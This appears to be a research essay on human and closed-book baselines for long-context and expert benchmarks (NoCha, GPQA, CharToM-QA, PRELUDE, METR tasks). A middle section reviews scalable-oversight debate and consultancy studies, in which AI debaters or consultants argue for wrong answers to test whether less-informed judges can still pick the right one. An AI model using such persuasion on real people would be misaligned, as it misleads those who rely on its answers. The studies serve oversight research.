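The judgements clearly reflect a real difference between pairs, because five excerpts helped with the sentence-level pairs and hardly at all with the others. But with fifty excerpts, GPT-4o got 24 of the 58 "whole book" pairs right, while guessing on each claim independently would get at most 25% right, or about 14 or 15 pairs. For some of these pairs, less than a fifth of the book was evidently enough.

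The annotators may still be right about long-range context. A claim that compares a character's first and last chapters requires two distant parts of the book, and fifty well-chosen excerpts may include both. The category seems to combine claims of this kind with claims that depend on the whole story, such as a claim that something never happens, which one can confirm only by reading everything.

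No one has given these claims to people who hadn't read the books. If the judgements are right, someone shown the best single passage for each pair should be able to solve the 52.1% of pairs that need no more than one passage. Guessing on the rest would bring the score to at most 64%. A much higher score would mean that some of the "whole book" claims can be judged without the whole book, perhaps because the false versions sound less natural.

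### Evidence that is enough and evidence that is necessary

An annotator who cites a passage has shown that it was enough for them, together with whatever else they knew. Showing that the passage is necessary requires testing whether people can answer without it. Suppose a reader cites chapter 3 of the shop novel for the question about the cash box and never thinks of chapter 20, where Ines's brother adds up the bills for her because she can't. If an experimenter removed chapter 3, people who read the rest could still answer from chapter 20.

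In this case, the question would still need long-range context, since chapters 3 and 20 are both far from the snippet in chapter 31. The judgement is misleading only if someone can answer the question without any distant text, as with the café scene in *Friends*. Testing uninformed annotators is the natural way to check for this, because they can find and use such shortcuts without being able to explain how.

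Annotators can also underestimate how much text a question needs. Someone who already knows that Ines can't add may find the scene with the cash box clear and report that the snippet is enough. People who lack the background are not much better at judging this. PersoNet's non-readers were right only about 55% of the time on questions they thought they could answer from the text they were shown.

These judgements can help explain a gap. If informed annotators score 25 points higher but say that the snippet contains the answer to most of the questions the other group missed, the gap may come from better reading or more effort. CharToM-QA's split between direct and indirect questions served this purpose, and readers' advantage was concentrated on the indirect ones.

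The comparison is most useful question by question. If informed annotators say a question needs the book but most uninformed people get it right, builders should look for a shortcut. If most uninformed people get a question wrong even though informed annotators say the snippet is enough, the question may depend on background that the annotators no longer notice using. Each question needs more than one or two uninformed people, because two people guessing among four options will both be right about 6% of the time. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions that all need the book, about 60 would then appear to have shortcuts.

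## Experts compared with non-experts, and the gap as a scale for assisted judges

Some benchmarks separate their two groups by expertise that takes years to acquire, such as training in organic chemistry, rather than by knowledge someone could gain in a few evenings, such as the contents of a novel. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems also use the gap between the two groups' scores as a scale. They give uninformed people some kind of help, then measure how much of the gap that help closes.

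### GPQA's experts and non-experts

The best-known benchmark of this kind is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. To validate the questions, other experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field tried to answer them, as did skilled non-experts. The non-experts were doctoral candidates in other fields, according to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. They could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

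The experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, a gap of 31 points. Under the simple model of the gap, non-experts could answer only about 12% of the questions with half an hour of searching, and at least 41% required expertise.

The experts' score rises to 74% after a correction for mistakes they recognised in retrospect. (*Sanity Checks* attributes this correction to flawed questions, but the wording quoted in From the New World refers to the experts' own mistakes.) An expert answering these questions can expect to get about 65% right, while 74% is closer to the share of gold labels that experts accept after reconsidering. The non-experts' 34% had no such correction, so subtracting it from 74% would not give a fair gap.

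### Why validators' scores on the Diamond subset mislead

Most reports of model performance use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both expert validators got it right and most of the non-experts got it wrong. Because the validators' answers determined which questions were included, their scores on the subset overstate the experts' accuracy and understate the non-experts' accuracy.

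A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all questions are equally hard, an expert has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly and a non-expert 34%, and two experts and three non-experts try each question. About 31% of the questions would pass the Diamond rule. On those, the experts' recorded score would be 100% and the non-experts' about 20%, below the chance level of 25%. The gap would grow from 31 points to 80, but new experts would still score 65% and new non-experts 34% on the selected questions.

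The real questions differ in difficulty, so part of the wider gap on Diamond is probably genuine. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, gives the expert validators' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. It would be 100% under a strict version of the rule, so the selection presumably accepted some experts who had answered wrongly and then recognized their mistake.

A better ceiling requires experts who played no part in the selection. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI recruited some for the release of its o1 model. A news article that Human Progress reposted, *"In awe": scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, puts their score at just under 70%, about 11 points below the validators'. Selection probably explains much of the difference, but the new experts may also have had less time or less reason to try hard. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts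 or the time they had.

Whether o1 outperformed experts on GPQA Diamond depends on which expert score is used as the ceiling. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, above the new experts' score but below the validators' 81.3%. OpenAI's claim that o1 had surpassed human experts was reasonable, because the new experts are the fairer comparison. But there is no matching score from new non-experts, so the gap between experts and non-experts on Diamond remains unknown. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts as Diamond scores, although these figures are for GPQA as a whole. The 65% is still closer to the new experts' score than 81.3% is.

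The exact ceiling no longer matters much for current models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% as of 1 September 2026, about 25 points above the new experts. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions (16) may be invalid. A model scoring 95.45% gets only nine questions wrong, so if the estimate is right, the best model matched the gold label on at least seven invalid questions. It may have guessed those answers or seen them in training.

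### Knowledge, reasoning and long context

A gap that remains after non-experts have searched the web for half an hour shows that the questions depend on something hard to look up, but not whether that is facts or reasoning. From the New World argues that GPQA measures access to obscure information and that people wrongly promote it as a test of reasoning. *Sanity Checks* instead uses Diamond as a source of problems that demand deep, multi-step reasoning. The human scores cannot settle this disagreement, because an expert in physics has both learned the facts and practised the derivations.

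Scores by subject suggest that both views are partly right. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. It scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, on the physics questions, about 25 points higher in chemistry and only 8 in biology. The biology questions may therefore depend more on recall. A more direct test would be to give non-experts the relevant textbook chapter and measure how much the gap shrinks in each subject.

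As with BIOMRC, both groups see the same text, so neither reading of the gap concerns long context. A benchmark paper therefore cannot use a gap like GPQA's as evidence that models must process long inputs.

### A gap measured in time

Software work combines expertise with knowledge of a particular codebase. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the research organisation METR, compared maintainers and contractors on real issues from a METR repository. The maintainers knew the code, while the contractors were skilled professionals who had never worked on it. Maintainers graded every solution, giving 1 if they could merge it unchanged and 0.25 if it needed minor changes first.

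Both groups have recorded times for four issues:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra minutes | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer. The extra time varies much less than the ratio, from 64 to 93 minutes, as one would expect if newcomers need a roughly fixed amount of time to find their way around the code. If so, the ratio would shrink on longer jobs. Another issue took a maintainer 235 minutes, and with an extra 80 minutes a contractor would take only 1.3 times as long. There is no contractor time for that issue, and four cases are too few to be confident in the pattern.

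Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this difference, since two of the four contractor solutions were perfect and a third was good enough to merge. Similarly, uninformed annotators given the full text of a novel and unlimited time would end up about as accurate as informed ones, but would take several hours longer.

The gap also mixes two kinds of background, knowledge of the tools and knowledge of the particular code. Some contractors had to ask what DVC, a tool used in the repository, was, and an expert from elsewhere might have known that. Other delays came from not knowing the code, which is closer to not having read the novel. The AI models in the comparison, all from 2024, had knowledge of the tools but had difficulty with the wider codebase, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The choice of human group therefore matters a great deal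 when researchers describe a model by the length of the tasks it can do. For example, Issue 1 is an 81-minute task by the contractors' times but a five-minute task by the maintainers'.

### Placing an assisted judge between floor and ceiling

People who supervise an AI system may know less than the system does. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. In one proposed solution, debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge picks one. QuALITY's reading questions suit debate experiments well because researchers can make anyone a less informed judge by hiding the passage.

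The judges' score with help then falls somewhere between the floor and the ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (assisted score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The formula has the same form as Xia's measure of how well a model uses evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call it the performance gap recovered. In their experiments, language-model judges given only the question and two possible answers scored 48%, about chance. They scored 75.6% with a debate transcript and 92.5% with the full story. Debate added 27.6 of a possible 44.5 points, so it recovered 62% of the gap.

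A value of zero means the help was useless, and a negative value means it misled the judges. Correcting all three scores for random guessing leaves the value unchanged, but only if the scores come from questions with the same number of options, because the correction then multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

### What helped people who had not read the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers read QuALITY stories and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, supporting each argument with up to three snippets. They earned 10 cents when a judge chose the right answer they had argued for and 50 cents when a judge chose the wrong answer they had argued for. The 194 judges chose between two answers and had 90 seconds with the story. On the largest group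 of questions, about half the total, they got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the snippets added and 71.7% with snippets and arguments added.

The snippets helped the judges a little, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither side could point out weaknesses in the other's argument. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 had come to ignore the arguments because they considered them misleading.

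Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer each four-option question about a story, with help from an AI assistant that had the story in its input. Participants scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which closed 63% of the gap between their score alone and QuALITY's published human score of 93.5%. The assistant was unreliable and scored at most 66.9% by itself, so copying its answers would have closed 41% of the gap. The remaining 22 points came from people checking what it told them, often by asking for a quotation and searching for it in the story.

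The judges in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, could not open the story and read only what the debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, wrote and quoted. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half of the time, and judges were right 74% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

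Khan and colleagues found an advantage with stronger AI debaters, which produced several versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges scored 60% with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, and these verified quotations seem to account for much of the improvement. Model judges were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, which fits Parrish and colleagues' earlier findings with people.

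This makes the recovered share informative about the questions as well as the method. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, while the stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Since judges reached 88% accuracy on so little text, most of these questions can't require the whole story, even though they come from QuALITY's HARD subset. The debaters had in effect found the relevant passages for the judge. Of the debates the judge got wrong, Khan and colleagues classed 26% as having a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Those questions are better candidates for testing long-range understanding.

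### How a wrong floor or ceiling distorts the ratio

Khan and colleagues measured both ends of the scale for model judges. For people, they took the upper end from QuALITY, whose untimed readers scored 89% on the HARD subset. They note that 89% is a lower bound, because they kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Those readers also chose among four options, while Khan's judges had two. If the readers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, their score would correspond to about 93% with two options.

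The floor is uncertain too. The 60% comes from 24 questions, and the debates used 47 different ones. If everyone happened to guess five of the 24 correctly and the rest were coin tosses, the average would be 60%. In the similar experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with a confidence between 45% and 55%, so the true floor may be closer to 50%. The table shows how these choices affect the results.

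| Floor | Ceiling | Recovered by debate (88%) | Recovered by consultancy (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 97% | 62% |
| 60% | 100% | 70% | 45% |
| 50% | 89% | 97% | 72% |
| 50% | 100% | 76% | 56% |

Debate recovers nearly all of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and about 70% of it if the ceiling is 100%. The true ceiling is probably between the two, because new readers would miss some questions that the original readers all got right, as the new experts did on GPQA Diamond. When Khan and colleagues pooled the votes of six judges, accuracy with debate reached 98%, which confirms that 89% is too low, since 98% would be 131% of the gap under that ceiling.

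The choice of floor hardly affects the debate column but changes the consultancy column by about ten points. In general, if R is the share recovered, setting the ceiling one point too low overstates R by roughly R divided by the gap, and setting the floor one point too low overstates it by roughly (1 − R) divided by the gap. Both errors grow as the gap shrinks. With a gap of 40 points, they are about 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points when R is 0.7, and 0.5 and 2 when R is 0.2. Studies of very effective help therefore need an accurate ceiling, while studies of weak help need an accurate floor.

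Debate beats consultancy in every row, so the scale can safely rank methods that researchers tested on the same questions with the same people. Comparing percentages across papers is riskier. Bowman and colleagues also tested people on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, where assistance raised scores from 57.2% to 75.4%. That recovers 55% of the gap to a ceiling of 90%, but the ceiling was only a guess at how a committee of experts would do. If experts scored 80%, the same assistance would have recovered 80% of the gap.

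Leaving people out can also move the floor. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of their five QuALITY participants, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89% without help. Including them would have raised the floor from 48.6% to about 57%. The effect on the share of the gap recovered depends on the speed-reader's score with the assistant. If that score were 90%, the share would stay at about 62%, but the average gain would fall from 28 points to 23. The exclusion was defensible because the experiment was meant for people who lack the background, but it means the result describes people whom an assistant can help, rather than everyone.

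### Newer studies and their missing ceilings

Recent experiments have moved from questions about stories to factual claims, on which judges may already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading a debate or talking to a single AI consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate closed 19% of the gap between initial accuracy and a ceiling of 100%, or 26% if the ceiling is 90%, which may be more realistic for disputed claims.

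*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. The same people answered the same question before and after a debate, which avoids the mismatch between question sets in Khan's study. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting score is below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

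With a ceiling of 100%, debate recovered 28% of the gap when measured from that floor, but only 15% from a floor of 50%. The 28% shows how far debate corrected these particular people, while the 15% shows how much better than chance they ended up, which is more relevant to anyone who wants to rely on such judges.

Language models were much less suitable judges for this scale because they already answered most questions correctly before debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Because both models started only about 15 points below 100%, these moderate changes look dramatic when expressed as +37% and −43% of the gap.

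*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document supports a claim, both with and without the document. On 1,100 claims with human labels, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The same models were tested in both conditions, so differences in ability can't explain the gap, as they might for GPQA's two groups of people. Without the document, the best model beat the worst by only about a tenth of that gap, so greater ability did little to make up for the missing text.

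## Language models that know the book without being shown it

A language model's training data may include a famous novel, along with summaries and reviews of it. Papers sometimes report that models perform "on par" with people who haven't read a book, but even when both are given the same page, the model usually has prior knowledge of the book that the people lack.

In the invented novel about the shop, someone who sees only the snippet from chapter 31 can't know that Ines never learned arithmetic. A model could have learned this from a review. If it did, and it gets the same score as the person, it either didn't use that information or used it to make up for reading the snippet less well.

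### CharToM-QA's models and non-readers

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people who had not read the novels did only about as well as GPT-4o. They gave the 150 questions from their human study to GPT-4o and to two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered them once with the short excerpt and once with the extended one.

| Model | All questions, short | All questions, extended | Indirect questions, short | Indirect questions, extended |
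|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 50.4% | 40.2% |

Non-readers scored 41.3% with the short excerpt and 48.7% with the extended one. GPT-4o was six points ahead of them in one condition and almost seven behind in the other, so it was "on par" with them only on average.

GPT-4o's lead with the short excerpt came entirely from the indirect questions, whose answers are not in the excerpt. Non-readers got 33.7% of these right, and the three models beat them by 11 to 17 points. On the 46 direct questions, GPT-4o got about 24 right and the non-readers got 27. One would expect these results from a model that had some information about the novels but was no better than people at answering from the excerpt.

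Zhou and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen samples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In 76 of them, the model began by recalling the character's background or earlier events relevant to the question, which a person who had never read the novel could not have done. Of the other 24, 18 were about emotions, which probably depend less on a character's past. The count does not show whether the recollections were correct or determined the answers.

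Longer excerpts helped people but not the models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at connecting paragraphs, even when they can take in very long inputs, or that they may answer largely from memory of the books and reviews. If they rely on memory, a short excerpt already triggers most of what they know and a longer one adds little. Zhou and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which explanation is right. A test with unpublished novels would help, because longer excerpts should then benefit a model that had relied on memory but not one that can't connect paragraphs.

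Both explanations would account for unchanged scores, but all three models' scores fell by five to eight points. The fall may be specific to these 150 questions. On the full benchmark in Chinese, the language of the human study, when the excerpt grew, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by −0.7 to +2.5 points across the four question types.

### Closed-book tests

The usual way to find out what a model has already learned is a closed-book test, which gives it the question and any answer options but no text from the book. If the model beats chance, it must have used memory, common sense or clues in the question.

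On some benchmarks, giving a model the text doesn't improve its score. For the PRELUDE paper, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the public claims from NoCha, which are about classic novels. It judged 80.2% correctly without the book, compared with 50% for guessing, and 73.8% with twenty retrieved passages. A retrieval system that scores 75% on these claims could therefore be doing worse than no retrieval. *PonsRAG* (2026), which proposes a retrieval method for long stories, still uses the 126 public claims as one of its four tests. Its results on them would be much easier to interpret next to a closed-book score for the same model.

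*NovelQA* uses questions designed to reduce the influence of memory. It first tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and found that they usually failed on information spread over several chapters and on details unimportant to the main theme. About half of the questions come from templates that target these weaknesses. The paper also tests how much models rely on internal knowledge instead of the novel.

*NovelQA*'s main experiment works somewhat like a second closed-book test, apparently by accident. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, but the novels average more than 200,000, so the researchers cut the ends off the longer ones. When a question depended on text they had cut, GPT-4 could answer correctly only through memory, inference or luck. The paper reports lower accuracy when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens and treats this as a difficulty with very long inputs. For GPT-4, the missing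 text probably caused at least part of the decline.

### Matching characters from their names alone

Names can be enough for a model to identify a famous story. In ToM-in-AMC, the benchmark where people and models guess the speakers in film scenes, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the main characters' real names but no earlier scenes or descriptions. It identified 69.2% of the masked characters, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. When they changed the names and supplied twenty earlier examples instead, it identified 67.8%. GPT-4's knowledge of these films apparently helped it about as much as the twenty examples did.

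Memory does not account for all of the 69.2%, however, because the names also reveal gender, which can identify the only woman. Repeating the test with false names of the same gender, still without earlier scenes, would show how much of the score depends on recognising the film.

To limit the advantage, Yu and colleagues replaced the main characters' names with random English names of the same gender. GPT-4 did significantly worse after this change, which suggests that the real names had helped. But the new names still indicate the characters' gender, and the plot, the places and any famous lines remain. The human raters didn't need the renaming, because they had not seen the films.

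Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4's memory more directly. In their best method, which scored 68.2%, the model uses the earlier scenes to write a description of each character, then guesses the speakers from those descriptions. When they replaced the descriptions with GPT-4's own recollections of the characters, the score was 67.4%. They compare using these recollections to cheating, because they often revealed events from the test scenes.

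Renaming is less effective with novels, where a single page contains many other clues. ∞Bench swaps the names of important characters, but Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise the original novels from excerpts and identify the changed names. GPT-4o may also have recognised the stories despite the false names, so its 77% on ∞Bench without the book may not have come from common sense alone.

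### PRELUDE's invented back-stories

PRELUDE, published in 2025, still uses famous novels but tests them with invented material that no review discusses. Each item describes an experience a character might have had before the novel begins, and the task is to judge whether it is consistent with the book. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write these back-stories for 40 characters from 13 novels. They told the models not to contradict the originals, but annotators found contradictions in 361 of the 795 items.

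Some contradictions are easy to locate. In one example, a back-story has Eustace Scrubb from *The Chronicles of Narnia* born in London, but in the novel he is born in Cambridge. Others take several steps of reasoning to find. To reject one story about the Abbé Faria, a reader has to work out that he was in prison before the Bourbon Restoration, because he was arrested while Napoleon was still emperor.

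The paper reports that 88% of items need evidence from several parts of the novel. This matches the share left after removing the 94 "local" contradictions, such as the one about Eustace's birthplace, so it includes all 434 consistent items. Confirming that nothing in a book contradicts a back-story does in principle require the whole book, but someone who answers "consistent" whenever nothing seems wrong will get these items right without any evidence. Some of the "global" contradictions also need little reading. In one, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns magical marching techniques, which anyone who knows that the novel is largely realistic could reject.

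Readers scored 82% on a sample of 100 items. There is no comparable score for non-readers, so it is unclear how well people could do by judging plausibility alone. Always answering "consistent" would be correct for 55% of the full benchmark. The table shows the systems whose reasoning Yu and colleagues checked on the same 100 items.

| Available to the model | Model | Right answers | Right answers with valid reasons |
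|---|---|---|---|
| No text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 43% |
| No text | DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 47% |
| Retrieved passages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 47% |
| Retrieved passages | DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 47% |
| Retrieved passages | Qwen3-235B | 64.0% | 45% |
| Web research | OpenAI's DeepResearch | 63% | 51% |

The best score came from a model that was not given the book's text. Giving the models forty retrieved passages of 500 tokens each helped some of the weaker ones, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 68.7% to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues observe that models with passages tended to reject too many back-stories over minor or debatable inconsistencies. Web research didn't help much either, presumably because few websites discuss questions such as whether Faria could have studied Indian medicine. Training Qwen3-32B on the items outside the human sample did not improve its performance.

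The models' reasons were much worse than their answers. Readers gave valid reasons for 79 of their 82 right answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro without the text did so for only 43 of about 70 in its best run. Tossing a coin on the other 57 items would have got about 28 right, close to Gemini's 27. DeepResearch gave valid reasons for 51 items and got only 12 of the other 49 right, far fewer than coin tosses would have. Its bad reasons usually led to wrong answers, so checking only its answers would have been less misleading than checking only Gemini's.

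The 43 valid reasons are also strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro knew these novels. A few might require only familiarity with the genre, but a person who had read none of the books could hardly explain 43 of the 100 cases correctly.

None of these systems had the whole novel in its input. The books average 408,000 tokens, and the retrieved passages total about 20,000. The results therefore show that memory, search and short excerpts were not enough for these models, but they do not show how well a model could do with the whole book. Having the full text made a large difference in Du and colleagues' SagaScale benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.1% with three retrieved passages, 60.6% when it could search repeatedly, and 79.6% with the full novel.

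### Whether a closed-book model can replace uninformed people

Testing a model without the book is much cheaper than recruiting non-readers and can cover every question, but the result can be a very misleading floor. CharToM-QA tested both on the same questions. With the short excerpt, the gap between readers and non-readers was 18 points. If DeepSeek-R1 had stood in for the non-readers, the gap would have been about 5 points, and the benchmark would have seemed hardly to depend on the novels.

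Using a weak model as the floor would cause the opposite error, making CharToM-QA seem to depend on the novels more than it does. Mistral-7B scored 28.6% on the benchmark's Chinese questions about characters' intentions, barely above the 25% chance level. Benchmark builders can therefore get a gap of almost any size by choosing the model.

If a strong model does badly without being shown the book, common sense and clues in the answer options are probably not enough to answer the questions, and most people who haven't read the book would presumably do badly too. A high score is ambiguous, because it may come from memory that these people don't have. A low score can also mislead, because a model may decline to answer when it has no text.

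The substitution works best when the model did not see the book in training. *Narrative World Model* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 272 questions about a private collection of fiction. The model scored zero without supporting material and 29.4% with the system's stored notes about the story. With unpublished books like these, a model is uninformed in much the same sense as a person who hasn't read them, although it may be better or worse at guessing.

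Benchmarks based on famous books need two baselines. Scores from people who haven't read the book show whether the questions can be answered without it. The model's own score without the text shows how much of its score with the text could have come from what it already knew. This second baseline has to come from the same model being tested, because models differ in what they remember.

### How long the remedies last

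The simplest protection against a model already knowing the book is to use recent books. Of the 67 novels in NoCha, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models of early 2024 had little chance to learn about them. Karpinska and colleagues also keep most of the claims private and have promised to add new books. Keeping the claims private protects the labels, but it can't keep the novels, or reviews of them, out of later training data, so a novel from 2023 offers little protection against a model trained in 2026. Adding new books restores the protection, but scores from different years are then based on different questions.

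New claims about old books, as in PRELUDE, should protect a benchmark for longer, since they require some reasoning even when the model can recall the plot. Memory can still help, though. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both scored about five points higher on PRELUDE's public-domain novels than on the whole benchmark (measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms), perhaps because these texts appeared more often in their training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored three points lower. The protection will weaken as models' recall of novels approaches that of people who have read them several times, and it will fail for any items whose labels end up in training data.

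Filtering only removes questions that existing models can answer without the book. After SagaScale's filter, no model that Du and colleagues tested got more than 11.7% of the remaining questions right in a closed-book test. But the questions came from Wikipedia and Baidu Baike pages about the novels, so a later model that remembers these pages better could answer many of them. Builders would then have to repeat the filter and lose more questions.

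Yang and colleagues combine a filter with a new metric in *100-LongBench*. They first exclude questions that a model can answer without any context. They then compare the score on long inputs with the average score on inputs of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens:

(score on long input − score on short inputs) / score on short inputs

Comparing each model's long-input score with its own short-input score identifies models whose performance holds up as the input grows. On RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher average score than Yi-34B, but at 128,000 tokens it had lost 31% of its short-input score, compared with 17% for Yi-34B.

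The metric does not subtract a closed-book score, so it relies on the filter to deal with memory. If a model scores 40% without any text, 80% with a short text and 60% with a long one, the formula gives a loss of 25%. Subtracting the 40% from both scores first would give a loss of 50%, because the text added 40 points when it was short and only 20 when it was long.

Subtraction is the most durable remedy because researchers can measure a closed-book score for every new model. But it becomes less informative as that score rises. GPT-4o's closed-book score of 80.2% on NoCha's public claims leaves less than 20 points for the text to add, and the retrieved passages lowered its score. Subtraction also assumes that memory and text contribute separately. A model that half remembers a novel may need only one page to recall the rest, and the improvement would then look like careful reading.

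### Whether readers are still ahead

Readers outscored the models in the studies that tested both. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 71.8% on NovelQA's multiple-choice questions, 25 points below people who knew the books. In 2025, readers led DeepSeek-R1 by 13 points on CharToM-QA with the extended excerpt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by the same margin on PRELUDE. (The PRELUDE paper reports a lead of more than 15 points, but in F1 rather than accuracy.) These models are well over a year old, and the readers' lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

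Newer tests of long inputs have mixed results, and they mostly compare models with each other rather than with human readers. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could report a novel's plot, the makeup of its world and how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is shorter than most novels. Du and colleagues, however, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed stable up to a million tokens.

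The tasks may explain the difference. A question based on an encyclopedia's plot summary often concerns a major event, and a model can answer it after finding the right scenes. But a model has to track small clues throughout the book to say how much time has passed. The study by Hamilton and colleagues appeared in March 2026, so it also provides little evidence about models released since then.

Two later benchmarks that don't use novels had similar results. *LEAPS* (2026), from October, reports that leading models score near the maximum on simple recall tests with 512,000 tokens of input, and argues that several seemingly harder benchmarks, including LongBench v2, still test only recall. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic tasks, but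 their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Models can now find isolated facts in book-length inputs very reliably, but these results don't show whether they understand a novel as well as someone who has read it.

PRELUDE already has its readers' answers, so its comparison could be updated without recruiting anyone. Giving a current model the whole novel for each of the 100 items would take about 41 million tokens of input. The same model would also have to answer without the novel. Otherwise, if it matched the readers, nobody could tell whether it had used the supplied text or remembered the book from training.

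## Small human samples set against full test sets

NovelQA has 2,305 questions, and people answered 100 of them. PersoNet has 7,369 English questions in its development and test sets, and people answered 160. These samples are small because each question needs someone who has read the right book, whereas running a model on the full set is easy. Papers tend to report the human score on the subset next to a model's score on the full set. The human score is imprecise because the sample is small, and the subset may be easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark.

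### Intervals for the published gaps

The questions in a subset stand for all the similar questions that the builders could have asked, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For answers that are right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

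Neither the PersoNet nor the CharToM-QA paper gives an interval for its gap, but one can be calculated from the published percentages. PersoNet's 67.92% for readers fits 108 right answers out of 159, and its 42.50% for non-readers fits 68 out of 160, so one reader's answer seems to be missing. The standard errors of these two scores are 3.7 and 3.9 points, so the standard error of the gap is 5.4 points. The other intervals in the table come from the same calculation.

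| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PersoNet, readers over non-readers | 25.4 | 15 to 36 |
| CharToM-QA, readers over non-readers, short excerpt | 18.0 | 7 to 29 |
| CharToM-QA, readers over non-readers, extended excerpt | 13.3 | 2 to 24 |
| CharToM-QA, readers over DeepSeek-R1, short excerpt | 5.3 | −6 to 17 |
| CharToM-QA, readers over DeepSeek-R1, extended excerpt | 13.3 | 2 to 24 |
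| PersoNet, best model over non-readers | 6.3 | −5 to 17 |

The gaps between readers and non-readers are very probably real, but their size is uncertain. Under the simple model of the gap, at least 32% of PersoNet's questions need the book. Allowing for sampling error, that minimum could be anywhere from 19% to 45%. For CharToM-QA with the extended excerpt, it could be from 3% to 33%.

The readers' lead over DeepSeek-R1 with the short excerpt (59.3% to 54.0%) is well within the margin of error. PersoNet states that non-readers perform only about as well as the best model, and that difference is also well within the margin of error. However, an interval that includes zero doesn't show that two scores are equal, and this one is consistent with the model scoring as much as 17 points higher.

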